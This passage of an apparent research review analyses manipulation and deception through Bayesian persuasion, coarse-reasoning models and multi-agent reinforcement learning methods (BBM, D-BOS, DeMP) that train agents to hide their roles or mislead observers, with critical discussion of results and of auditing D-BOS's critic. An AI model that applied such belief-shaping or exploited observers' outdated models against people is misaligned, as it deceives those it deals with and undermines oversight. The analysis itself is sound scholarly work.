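The investigation doesn't make the judge's decisions any more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's test she is still right in 70, because she rightly acquits 40 people and rightly convicts 30. A perfect test would have made her right every time. The comparison Klenk suggests also indicates that the prosecutor is indifferent to reasons, since someone who wanted to inform the judge would have ordered the perfect test. The judge also sends 30 innocent people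 to prison whom she would have acquitted without any evidence.

The judge, however, has no reason to regret any of her verdicts. She would decide the same way even if she knew everything about the prosecutor's motives. If a poor county could afford only a crude test with a false positive rate of 3/7, she would see the same readings and draw the same conclusions, and nobody would say that the county had manipulated her. The only difference is that the prosecutor could have ordered a better test. That seems a good reason to blame him, but it doesn't show that the judge reasoned badly.

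The judge's standard of proof also limits how many convictions the prosecutor can win. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, his best test would produce about 33 convictions, only 3 of them of innocent people. Much of the harm in the example therefore comes from her willingness to convict at even odds. On balance, it is more natural to say that the prosecutor has too much control over what evidence exists than that he manipulates the judge. He still manipulates her on Klenk's account, and people drawn to that account will probably count this in its favour.

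This defence of the prosecutor depends on the judge knowing how the test works. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the commitment assumption is strong, but they give cases where it is roughly true. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Commitment also helps the sender, because no other way of communicating with a rational receiver would gain him more. No prosecutor can therefore get a judge who understands his method to convict more than 60% of defendants.

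### Leaving out the other tests

In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the prosecutor withhold test results does not change the outcome, provided that the judge knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he reports. She can then treat silence as a sign that the result went against him.

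Suppose instead that she doesn't know how many tests he ran. Each test always reads "guilty" for a guilty defendant and does so 20% of the time for an innocent one, with independent errors. The prosecutor runs three tests on everyone and, if any of them reads "guilty", reports only one such reading. An innocent defendant gets at least one "guilty" reading with probability $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$, so out of 100 defendants he can report one for all 30 who are guilty and about 34 of the 70 who are innocent.

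Each report is true. A judge who knew about the three tests would put the probability of guilt at 30/64, or 0.47, and acquit, but one who thinks there was only one test puts it at $0.3/(0.3 + 0.14) = 0.68$ and convicts. The prosecutor gets 64 convictions, more than he could have won with any test if the judge had understood his methods.

The error shows up in her average belief. She assigns guilt a probability of 0.68 about 64% of the time and 0 the rest of the time, which averages to 0.44, although only 30% of defendants are guilty. A single case can't reveal the error, because well-informed observers are also sometimes confident and wrong. But if an observer's average belief over many cases differs from the true frequency, the observer has the wrong model of its evidence.

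This looks much more like manipulation. The influence is hidden in a sense that applies to programs as well as judges, since an accurate description of the prosecutor's policy would undo it. It also creates a systematically false belief, as the charity did when it did not disclose its overheads. It is less clear whether the judge reasoned badly. If she had no reason to suspect other tests, an ideal reasoner in her position would have made the same mistake.

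### Accurate averages and false beliefs

An observer can make the same kind of mistake when nobody withholds anything, if it pools evidence from situations it should keep apart. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models agents who know the correct average of others' behaviour over a group of situations, but not how others behave in each one. The agents assume the simplest behaviour that fits the averages. The theory formalizes what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by who they are and neglect their situation.

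The working paper, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, illustrates this with the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Honest people slightly enjoy looking others in the eye and always do it. Manipulative people slightly dislike it and do it only when they have something to gain. Let half of all people be honest, and let a quarter of encounters be ones in which there is something to gain. Over all encounters, manipulative people then make eye contact 25% of the time. An observer who knows only this average, and who sees someone make eye contact, concludes that the person is honest with probability

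$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

But the observer has to decide only when there is something to gain, and in those encounters everyone makes eye contact, so the correct probability is still 0.5. If the observer trusts people only at 0.75 or above, manipulative people win its trust every time. This would stop working if such encounters made up more than a third of the total, because manipulative people would then make eye contact too often on average for it to be reassuring.

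Ettinger and Jehiel also work through a case in which the false belief costs the observer more than it could ever lose by playing safe. Two players play the following game twice, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5 | 3 |
| **Down** | 0 | 7 |
| **Bottom** | 5.5 | 0 |

The column player can hold its expected loss over the two rounds to 70/9 (about 7.8), whatever the other player does, by choosing Left 4/9 of the time. Half of the row players are fully rational. The other half are coarse, meaning they know only how often the column player chooses each column over the two rounds together. The column player is also coarse, but it has separate averages for the two kinds of row player.

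In equilibrium, coarse row players choose Up twice, and rational ones choose Up and then Down. The column player correctly learns from its records that coarse players always choose Up and rational players choose it half the time. So when it sees Up in the first round, it raises its probability of facing a coarse player from 1/2 to 2/3. This is a mistake, because both kinds always open with Up. It then expects Up again with probability 5/6 and plays Right, which is the better reply to Up but loses 7 to a player who switches to Down. Rational row players win 12 in total and coarse ones win 8, so the column player loses 10 on average.

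More experience of the same kind wouldn't help the column player, because its records are already accurate. It would have to start recording the two rounds separately. If an observer understood the strategies, no agent could, on average, make the observer more confident that the agent was of a type other than its own.

*Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) describes an employer who watches a new employee during a probation period and then decides whether to monitor them closely or leave them alone. Employees work hard only when they are monitored or when hard work benefits them. A rational employer would therefore monitor everyone after probation, so nobody would work hard during it.

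In Jehiel's model, an employer knows only how hard patient and impatient employees work on average over their whole time in the job. Impatient employees slack during probation, but the employer then monitors them and they work hard from then on, so their average is high. Patient employees work hard for about half of the probation period, but the employer then leaves them alone and they slack, so their average is low. The next employer misses that monitoring causes the impatient employees' effort, and so takes hard work during probation as a sign that an employee is impatient. The employer then stops monitoring that employee, even though only patient employees work hard during probation.

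People seem open to this kind of deception. In the experiment reported in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), about a quarter of the time, senders whose interests opposed the receiver's told the truth until one especially important period and then lied. This strategy earned more than the others observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in that period. A model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely could account for the results, but the standard rational model could not.

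Whether coarse reasoning is a flaw depends on its source. Jehiel allows that the observer may have received only summary figures from other people, may find some distinctions more salient than others, or may pool its data to learn faster. An employer who has seen only summary figures lacks information, whereas one who has the full records and ignores the dates is reasoning badly. Even with summary figures, though, a careful employer could ask why anyone would work hard after monitoring stops. The deceiver exploits the same false belief in each case, so an account of manipulation that requires a flaw in the target will treat these cases differently even though they are very similar for the deceiver.

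### Persuasion between learning agents

Information design is economists' term for the general problem of choosing what others will observe. It differs from cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and the sender commits to nothing, and from costly signalling, in which messages are credible because sending them lowers the sender's payoff. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), all three appear in multi-agent reinforcement learning, "usually unnamed". Researchers in that field tend to ask whether two networks will learn to use a channel at all, while game theorists ask whether either party would want to stop using it.

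In the messaging game that Lin and colleagues set up, the exchange repeats at every time step. The sender sees the full state of the environment and the receiver sees part of it, and the receiver's action determines both agents' rewards and the next state. Economists express the condition that makes the receiver willing to follow the signals as an obedience constraint. If each signal recommends an action $a$, then for every alternative $a'$,

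$$\sum_s P(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\,\big[w(s,a) - w(s,a')\big] \ge 0$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, $\varphi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the sender recommends $a$ in that state, and $w$ is the receiver's payoff. The constraint means that no other action would give the receiver a higher average payoff across the states in which the sender recommends $a$. For the prosecutor's recommendation to convict, the constraint is $0.3 - 0.7x \ge 0$, so the largest possible $x$ is again 3/7. *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (2026) applies a stricter version to several agents, so that no agent can gain at any step by being the only one to disobey, whatever information it has by then.

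The constraint is harder to satisfy when both agents start out untrained. The sender's signals are then close to random, so the receiver learns to ignore them, which leaves the sender with nothing to gain from making them informative. Neither agent can fix this alone. Lin and colleagues trained the sender with a gradient that includes the effect of its signals on the receiver's actions, and penalised it for breaking the obedience constraint. They also let signals describe the state instead of naming an action, because a receiver that can only obey or ignore a command quickly learns to ignore a sender that is sometimes wrong.

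They tested this on a problem much like the prosecutor's. A professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and gets a reward of 1 for every student a recruiter hires. The recruiter gets 1 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one. The professor's best policy is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, so that the recruiter hires two thirds of all students. The professor learned this policy with the obedience constraint. Without it, the agents ended up ignoring each other. An older method called DIAL, in which the receiver passes gradients back to the sender to help it communicate, led to honest letters. The gradient also mattered in a second task, where the sender had to guide a receiver around a grid towards one apple while the receiver wanted another.

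Lin and colleagues call the learned signalling "somewhat deceptive" but say that it does not harm social welfare, which they measure by adding the two agents' rewards. The sum is a poor measure here because it ignores how the rewards are divided. Honest letters give the professor and the recruiter 1/3 each per student, while the professor's best policy gives the professor the whole 2/3 and the recruiter nothing. "Deceptive" is also an odd word for a policy that the recruiter has learned to interpret correctly. The signal for a strong student was 1 in some training runs and 0 in others, and the recruiter understood either, so neither signal had a fixed meaning that could make it false.

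In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) had both agents learn the letter problem by trial and error. The professor announced its policy before each batch of 50 letters. Over 200,000 letters, it settled mainly on recommending all strong students and 45% of weak ones, or on the same policy with the two signals swapped. The professor earned 0.54 per student and the recruiter 0.06, compared with theoretical values of 0.67 and 0.

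Their analysis also shows what protects the receiver. Let the sender recommend the receiver's best action with probability $p$, and its own favourite action otherwise. The receiver will go along with this if

$$p \ge \frac{U_0 - V_{RS}}{V_{RR} - V_{RS}}$$

where $U_0$ is what the receiver could earn alone, $V_{RR}$ is what it earns if it always gets the advice that is best for it, and $V_{RS}$ is what it earns if it always gets the advice that is best for the sender. In the letter problem these are 0, 1/3 and −1/3, so $p$ must be at least 1/2. A recruiter whose own interviews would earn it 0.2 per student could hold out for 0.8, and the professor could then recommend only a fifth of the weak students. When Sreenivas and Larson let the sender charge for its information, it learned to take much of what the receiver gained, and it charged more when the receiver could see less for itself.

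A learning receiver often has to work out the sender's policy from experience. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) argues that this comes to much the same thing as commitment, since over a long interaction each agent becomes aware of the other's strategy. But it can take a long time, and the delay can hurt the sender. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a receiver that counts how often each signal has accompanied each state. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss in round $k$, compared with facing a receiver that knows the policy, is at most

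$$\sum_s \sqrt{\frac{p(s)}{k}}\;\frac{\nu(y_s)}{d(y_s)}$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the sender sends signal $s$, $y_s$ is the correct belief after that signal, $\nu$ measures how uncertain that belief is, and $d$ is its distance from the nearest belief at which the receiver would switch to another action. After a "guilty" reading from the prosecutor's best test, that distance is zero, so the bound guarantees him nothing.

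A judge who has learned the truth about 20 past "guilty" readings shows how much this can matter. With the 3/7 test, fewer than half of those 20 defendants will have been guilty about 41% of the time, and she will then acquit. The prosecutor gets about 35 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60. A test with a false positive rate of only 1/5 produces fewer "guilty" readings, but she almost always acts on them, and he gets about 43. A sender facing an inexperienced but careful receiver therefore has a selfish reason to be more honest. (Learners that update by trial and error in other ways can be easier to exploit.)

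Receivers that care about the future can also resist. Lin and colleagues point out that a recruiter might refuse to hire anyone, even when hiring is worthwhile in the short run, to force the professor to write more honest letters. They suggest guaranteeing the receiver a minimum gain. If the recruiter had to gain at least 0.1 per student, for example, the professor could recommend at most 35% of weak students instead of 50%. Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming a series of short-sighted receivers, as in the Markov persuasion processes that *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) uses.

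*Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that persuading a far-sighted receiver is a bargaining problem. It discusses an earlier scheme in which the sender threatens to stop providing information for good if the receiver ever disobeys. The receiver may then follow a recommendation that is bad for it now to keep getting useful ones later. The sender therefore influences the receiver through this threat as well as through evidence.

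In *Learning to Design Information* (2026), the sender learns its policy from past signals and responses. The receiver is long-lived, has its own prior, and chooses its responses knowing how the sender learns. It can therefore act against its immediate interest to shape what the sender learns, while the sender is trying to influence it.

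## Shaping beliefs about an agent's role

In hidden-role games like Avalon, players don't know which side the others are on. An agent can influence what the others believe about its role only through actions that also have other effects. For example, a spy's votes and missions help decide the game, and the other players also treat them as evidence of its role.

### A bonus for misleading actions

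*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduced Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM), on which the D-BOS method directly builds. BBM gives the shaper a bonus reward when its action is expected to make an observer less confident of the shaper's true role. The calculation assumes that observers update by Bayes' rule, that everyone knows how each role behaves, and that players reason about what others think of them but no further.

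What an action reveals depends on what the observer thinks the shaper has seen. If a player fires towards a general it is supposed to kill, an observer who knows that the player has spotted the general will draw the obvious conclusion. An observer who thinks that the player hasn't noticed the general may not. The shaper therefore has to estimate the observer's picture of the shaper's own view, written here as $h$, and then calculates

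$$\rho = \frac{\pi_*(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\, b(z)}$$

Here $\pi_*$ is the policy of the shaper's true role, $\pi_z$ is the policy of role $z$, and $b(z)$ is the shaper's estimate of the probability the observer gives to role $z$. Aitchison and colleagues call $\rho$ the Bayes factor, the number by which Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's probability of the true role. The bonus is $-\log\rho$, which is positive when that probability falls and negative when it rises.

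Suppose there are two roles and the observer gives each a probability of 0.5. The shaper takes an action that has probability 0.2 in its true role and 0.6 in the other. Then

$$\rho = \frac{0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.5$$

The observer's probability of the true role falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the shaper gets a bonus of $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If the observer had already been certain of the role, acting innocent would have given $\rho = 1$ and a bonus of zero.

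### Why the average bonus cannot be positive

The shaper can't get 0.69 every time. If it takes this action 20% of the time, it does something else 80% of the time, which the other role does 40% of the time. In those cases $\rho$ is 0.8/0.6, the observer's probability of the true role rises to 0.67, and the shaper loses 0.29. Its average bonus is $0.2 \times 0.69 - 0.8 \times 0.29 = -0.09$.

Taking the misleading action more often doesn't help if the observer knows about the change. If the agent takes it 60% of the time, the two roles behave identically, so no action moves the observer's belief and the bonus is always zero. At 90%, the action becomes evidence of the agent's true role.

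The same holds for any number of roles and actions. Let $m(a) = \sum_z b(z)\,\pi_z(a)$ be the probability with which the observer expects action $a$ from a player whose role it doesn't know. If the observer has the real policies and the real context, the shaper's average bonus is

$$\sum_a \pi_*(a)\,\big[-\log \rho(a)\big] = -\sum_a \pi_*(a) \log \frac{\pi_*(a)}{m(a)} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_* \,\|\, m) \le 0$$

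The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The shaper's average gain is therefore at most zero, which it achieves by behaving exactly as the observer expects a player of unknown role to behave. It can hide its role this way, but it can't systematically mislead the observer.

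Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove a closely related result about the probability itself. A Bayesian observer's average probability of the true state is at least as high as the prior, and strictly higher unless the evidence is uninformative. In the example it rises from 0.5 to 0.58. A companion paper, also titled *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), adds that each further observation raises the average or leaves it unchanged, so a shaper does no better by waiting. This is consistent with the rule that a Bayesian's beliefs average to the prior, because the average in that rule is over all the players the observer might be facing, whereas Hart and Rinott average only over players who have the role in question.

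Hart and Rinott also warn that, in games with more than two roles, their result can fail for a group of roles if the true role is only one member of the group. Suppose a blue observer faces five other players, of whom three are blue, one is green and one is red. Red copies blue exactly, while green behaves in an unmistakably different way. After watching the red player, the observer rules out green and raises its probability that this player is blue from 3/5 to 3/4. The observer has reasoned correctly, yet it now trusts an enemy more than before. Its probability that the player is red also rises, from 1/5 to 1/4, so BBM would penalise red for behaviour that may well help it win.

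### Hiding a goal without a model of the observer

The divergence in this derivation also appears in an earlier paper, *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*. DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to maximise its reward plus $\beta I$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the agent's goal and its actions. They calculate $I$ as the average divergence between the agent's policy for its current goal and its average policy over all goals. A positive $\beta$ makes the agent signal its goal, while a negative one makes it hide the goal. If $I$ is zero, watching the agent's actions doesn't help an observer guess its goal.

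One agent, Alice, trained alone on a small grid with a goal in either the top left or the top right corner. With a negative $\beta$, she walked straight up and turned towards the goal only when she had to. With a positive $\beta$, her first step usually revealed the goal. A second agent, Bob, had to work out the goal by watching her. He took about 30% longer to reach it when Alice was hiding it.

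In a second game, Alice could use a key that opened only the correct door or walk further to fetch a master key that opened both. When she had no reason to hide her goal, she took the short route, and Bob reached the door first or tied with her nearly every time. In about half of the training runs with a negative $\beta$, she learned to fetch the master key, and in those runs Bob beat or tied her much less than half the time. Bob trained against Alice's finished policy, so he had ample opportunity to learn what her moves meant. He was slower because he lacked information, and we need not assume he had a false belief.

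BBM tracks what a particular observer believes and can see, whereas Alice, in Strouse and colleagues' method, hides her goal from everyone equally. This difference is more important than the one Aitchison and colleagues give, which is that BBM puts deception into the reward and so lets an agent plan for later opportunities to deceive. Strouse and colleagues also add their information term to the reward at every step.

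### Observers with an outdated model

To get a positive bonus on average, a shaper needs an observer whose model is wrong. Suppose the shaper in the first example starts taking the misleading action 60% of the time, but the observer still expects 20%. The average bonus is then $0.6 \times 0.69 - 0.4 \times 0.29 = 0.30$, and the observer's average probability of the true role falls from 0.5 to 0.42. If $q$ is how the shaper really behaves, and hats mark what the observer expects, the average bonus is

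$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \hat\pi_*) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \hat m)$$

This is positive when the observer would consider the shaper's behaviour less likely from a player in the shaper's true role than from a player it knows nothing about.

Ettinger and Jehiel illustrate the mistake with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The kids know that the wolf has a rough voice and black feet, and they use these signs to turn him away twice. Each time they tell him why, so he learns what to disguise. He comes back with a soft voice and a whitened paw, and they let him in.

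Aitchison and colleagues describe BBM as closest to Ettinger and Jehiel's model of deception. The comparison is a little odd because deception in that model works only on people with a coarse understanding of how others behave, whereas BBM assumes that everyone knows each role's policy.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts both hiding the truth (dissimulation) and fabricating a false picture (simulation) as deception. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. They count a fixed, publicly known strategy as non-deceptive even if it is random, because they regard randomness as mere unpredictability. By this standard, a spy in Avalon whose habits are public knowledge doesn't deceive anyone by voting as loyal players do. That seems reasonable, because the other players know exactly how little they can learn from its votes.

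Observers can also learn to predict a deceptive agent's goal. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that crosses a grid towards one of five possible goals while an observer tries to predict which. The observer, a neural network, predicted the goal from roughly the first half of each path. It trained first on honest paths, then learned from the full path and the true goal after each of 400 episodes.

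An older deceptive method that took much the same path each time did well at first, because the observer had seen little deception, but the observer soon learned to recognise it. An agent that adjusted its path after each episode also became easier to predict, because each adjustment responded to an observer that had since changed. Cao and colleagues' own method, DeMP, also trains the agent's starting policy to anticipate how the observer is likely to learn. Throughout, the observer assigned a lower probability to the agent's true goal under DeMP than under the other methods. In a version where pirates chased the agent towards its predicted goal, the pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer learned, but the increase was slowest for DeMP.

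DeMP keeps working because it changes its behavior before the observer has finished learning it. The observer learns from every episode but is still wrong about the next one, so the shaper benefits from a false model without relying on any obvious flaw in the observer's reasoning.

### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues tested BBM in Rescue the General, a game they built for the purpose. Six soldiers move around a grid and can see only a few squares in each direction. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find and kill the general. One green soldier scores points by harvesting trees and has no stake in the general's fate. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The soldiers can't send messages, so they have to judge each other by how they move and whom they shoot.

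Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents in which red received the BBM bonus and four in which it didn't. They kept the bonus to roughly a quarter of red's reward so that red would still try to win. By the end of training, blue soldiers gave the true role of each player an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. A blue soldier that used only the number of soldiers on each team would score 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red soldiers made blue's predictions worse than if it had observed nothing.

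The two scores are geometric averages, so they measure the average log probability of the true role. If the head-count figure is on the same scale, the divergence argument applies directly, and an observer with the right model can't expect to do worse than the head count. A score that was really below 0.659 would therefore be an important finding, because it would show that red had exploited a wrong model. However, the 95% confidence interval around 0.617 runs from about 0.54 to 0.70, which includes 0.659, so the result is compatible with red either misleading blue or merely hiding.

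Blue's model was plausibly wrong. Blue's network learned to predict roles from examples rather than by explicitly using Bayes' rule. Red's behaviour was still changing as the network learned, so the network may always have been somewhat out of date.

The bonus improved red's results only slightly. Red scores 10 for killing the general, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue rescues him. It averaged −7.21 with the bonus and −8.71 without it, so blue still won at least four games out of five. The difference appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to find a winning strategy against deceptive opponents, but its final score was about the same.

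The green soldier never received a bonus for deception. It behaved honestly at first, but its actions became more misleading about its role as training went on. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass as green, which made blue hostile to green soldiers, so green had to hide its role to survive. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though it had an enemy to hide from. Either deception helped red less than one might think, or it was too hard to discover by trial and error.

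### How D-BOS works

Sane and colleagues developed differentiable belief-based opponent shaping (D-BOS) to fix two faults they see in BBM. BBM always pushes observers away from the truth, even when the shaper would do better if they knew its role. They also argue that BBM is short-sighted because it scores each action separately.

The second criticism is only partly fair. Since $\rho$ is the factor by which the observer's probability for the true role changes at each step, the undiscounted bonuses over a whole game add up to the total fall in the log probability of that role. An agent that maximises this sum therefore has a reason to plan ahead. However, BBM does not estimate how much a change in belief helps the agent, so it rewards useless concealment as much as concealment that wins the game.

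D-BOS begins by rewriting Bayes' rule on a log scale, where multiplying by a likelihood becomes addition. The softmax function, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each by their sum, then turns the results back into probabilities:

$$b_{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell_t + \log b_t), \qquad \ell_t^z = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, z)$$

With starting beliefs of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.6, this gives 0.25 and 0.75, as before. The advantage is that the derivative is simple. The updated probability $b$ of a role rises at a rate of $b(1-b)$ per unit of log-likelihood under that role. At $b = 0.25$ the rate is about 0.19, but at $b = 0.99$ it is only 0.01, so the shaper can hardly move an observer's belief once the observer is nearly certain.

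A second network, the belief critic, estimates which beliefs are good for the shaper. It predicts the shaper's future reward from what the shaper sees and the estimated belief of every observer, and it learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards that followed. If spies usually lose once others suspect them, the critic will predict a low reward when others suspect the spy.

The program then combines the two parts:

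1. It takes the observers' estimated beliefs at some point in a recorded game.
2. It applies the softmax update $k$ times, using the shaper's next $k$ actions. Three misleading actions like the one in the example would take the probability of the true role from 0.5 to 0.036.
3. It feeds the resulting beliefs to the critic, together with what the shaper sees at that later point.
4. It differentiates the critic's value back through all $k$ updates to the weights of the shaper's policy, keeping the critic fixed.

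The result is the shaping term, the part of the gradient that runs through the target's beliefs. D-BOS adds it as a correction to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

The recorded actions stay fixed during this calculation, so the correction captures how a new policy would change the meaning of actions the shaper has already taken. PPO handles the choice of which actions to take instead. For example, the Avalon spy casts a telltale vote 60% of the time, while loyal players do so 20% of the time. A lower rate would have made the vote less suspicious in games where the spy cast it, and would have made the spy's restraint less reassuring in games where it didn't.

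If the spy's prospects fall in proportion to suspicion, these two effects almost cancel, and the remainder pushes the spy very slightly towards casting the vote more often. The spy benefits from restraint mainly because it produces the telltale evidence less often, an effect that D-BOS leaves to PPO. Sane and colleagues report that in complex games the shaping signal can be small or noisy compared with the rest of the gradient, and this near-cancellation may be one reason.

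### Errors in the shaper's picture of the observer

The shaper doesn't know exactly what each observer thinks the shaper can see. In the simplest version of D-BOS, which Sane and colleagues call canonical mode, the shaper uses its own observation as a stand-in. In estimated mode, a separate network predicts this for each observer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error this approximation causes in the log-likelihood of an action under any role. After $k$ steps, the errors in the estimated role probabilities add up to at most $2k\varepsilon$. With two roles, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $k = 3$, each probability is off by at most 0.15.

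The possible error in the gradient grows faster. Sane and colleagues prove that it is at most

$$\frac{(22|Z| - 18)\, k \,\max(L_V, L_g)}{b_{\min}^2}\,\big(k\,\varepsilon\, G_\pi + L_\pi\, \delta\big)$$

Here $|Z|$ is the number of roles, and $b_{\min}$ is the smallest probability in the true or estimated beliefs. $L_V$ and $L_g$ limit how sharply the critic's value and its slope change with belief. $G_\pi$ is the largest gradient of the policy's log-likelihoods, $L_\pi$ limits how sharply that gradient changes with the observation, and $\delta$ is the largest error in the estimated observation. Increasing $k$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the first part of the bound by 25, and reducing $b_{\min}$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the whole bound by 100. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, but the bound is a reason to look only a few steps ahead and to trust the gradient most while observers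 are unsure.

The bound doesn't cover cases where observers are wrong about how the shaper behaves. D-BOS calculates their beliefs with the shaper's current policy, as if they knew exactly what it does in each role and learned of every change immediately. Such observers can't, on average, lose confidence in the true role. So within its own model, D-BOS can reveal or hide the true role, but it can't systematically push observers away from it. If it does so in practice, that is because real observers are less well informed than those in the model.

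### Results in three games

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with BBM and with PPO alone. The errors are standard errors, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue the General, win rate | Coin game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.960 ± 0.147 |
| BBM | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.307 ± 0.285 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$ | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.000 ± 0.251 |
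| D-BOS, $k=3$ | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.013 ± 0.195 |
| D-BOS, $k=5$ | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.227 ± 0.848 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$, estimated mode | 0.557 ± 0.048 | | |
| D-BOS, $k=3$, estimated mode | 0.507 ± 0.012 | | |

The strongest evidence for D-BOS comes from estimated mode in Avalon. All six D-BOS runs, three for each value of $k$, had win rates of at least 0.49, while the best of the three PPO runs reached 0.40 and the best BBM run 0.44. Most of the other differences are small compared with the standard errors. In Rescue the General, for example, D-BOS with $k=3$ won twice as often as PPO, but the standard error of its win rate is larger than the gap between them.

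The Avalon results do not prove the need to plan beliefs several steps ahead, although Sane and colleagues say they do. In canonical mode the difference between $k=1$ and $k=3$ is well within the errors, and in estimated mode $k=1$ had the higher average. The poor result for $k=5$ in Rescue the General does fit their error bound, because the game's images make it harder to work out what others see.

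In the coin game, a shaper and three observers compete for coins on a small grid, and the shaper is secretly either altruistic or selfish. D-BOS made little difference there, apart from a higher but very uncertain average at $k=5$. The shaper gets a new role in every short game and can signal it only through its moves, so observers have little time to form a belief worth shaping.

BBM did worse than plain PPO in all three games, although Aitchison and colleagues had found a small benefit for red. Sane and colleagues think BBM makes an agent so unnaturally cautious that observers can tell it is hiding something. A simpler explanation is that the agent gives up points to hide its role when hiding doesn't help it win. The evidence that BBM is harmful is weak. In Avalon, it beat PPO in one of three runs, by 0.44 to 0.34, and lost clearly in the other two.

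In all of these comparisons, the shaper played against opponents that had trained alongside it. Sane and colleagues acknowledge that its strategies might not work on unfamiliar opponents. A new opponent could be easier to mislead because it wouldn't have learned how the shaper usually behaves, or harder to influence if it had never learned to infer anything from the shaper's actions.

### When reward decides what to reveal

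Sane and colleagues present the lack of a deception bonus in D-BOS as an improvement on BBM. It probably does improve performance, since an agent that can also reveal its role has more ways to win, but the benefit is less clear for anyone worried about manipulation. In BBM, a developer can find the bonus in the code and set it to zero. In Strouse's method, the sign of $\beta$ shows whether the agent is meant to share or hide information. The corresponding number in D-BOS sets only how strongly the agent shapes beliefs, in whichever direction earns more reward.

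Sane and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could use belief shaping to signal their intentions to human drivers. A car rewarded only for safe and quick journeys could learn both to signal honestly and to bluff. At one junction it might slow down early, so that another driver sees it will give way and goes first without hesitating. At the next it might keep its speed up until the last moment, so that the other driver wrongly concludes it won't stop, and waits.

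Drivers who met the car every day would learn that it always stops, so the bluff would no longer fool them, but it would still fool drivers who had never met one. They might be reasoning well from experience with other cars, yet the car would be taking advantage of what they don't know.

An agent also cannot always reveal its role to friends while hiding it from enemies. Consider a version of Avalon with five players in which the two spies don't know each other. A spy knows that one of the other four players is its partner, so it gives each of them a 0.25 probability of being a spy. A loyal player knows that two of the other four are spies, so it gives each of them 0.5. If a player casts the telltale vote, both probabilities for that player rise, the spy's to 0.5 and the loyal player's to 0.75.

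Sane and colleagues credit the success of estimated mode to the shaper deceiving its enemies while coordinating with its allies. To do both, the shaper needs information that only one group can see or interpret. But most of what happens in Avalon is public, and a higher win rate doesn't show that allies learned the shaper's role while enemies didn't.

Removing shaping methods wouldn't guarantee honest agents. The green soldier in Rescue the General had no deception bonus or belief critic, but it still learned to mislead because the game rewarded deception. A developer who wants to prevent deception therefore has to examine what the environment rewards as well as the training code.

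### Whether inspection answers the worry

Sane and colleagues argue that D-BOS is auditable because developers can inspect the critic and see directly what the agent is trying to make others believe. This is an advantage over methods that shape another network's weights, which have no obvious meaning. A developer could hold the state of an Avalon game fixed, vary the observers' beliefs, and see whether the critic predicts more reward when the observers think the spy is loyal.

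The critic's values might not distinguish hiding from misleading, because a spy that votes like everyone else and a spy that exploits outdated expectations both do better when others don't suspect them. The two cases differ in what the observers know, and D-BOS only estimates the observers' beliefs. Sane and colleagues say that real opponents need not follow Bayes' rule.

PPO also trains the policy directly on the game's rewards, so an agent could learn deceptive habits that depend little on the critic. Only the developer has access to the critic. Inspecting it may help a company or a regulator hold someone responsible, but it doesn't give the driver at the junction any more information.

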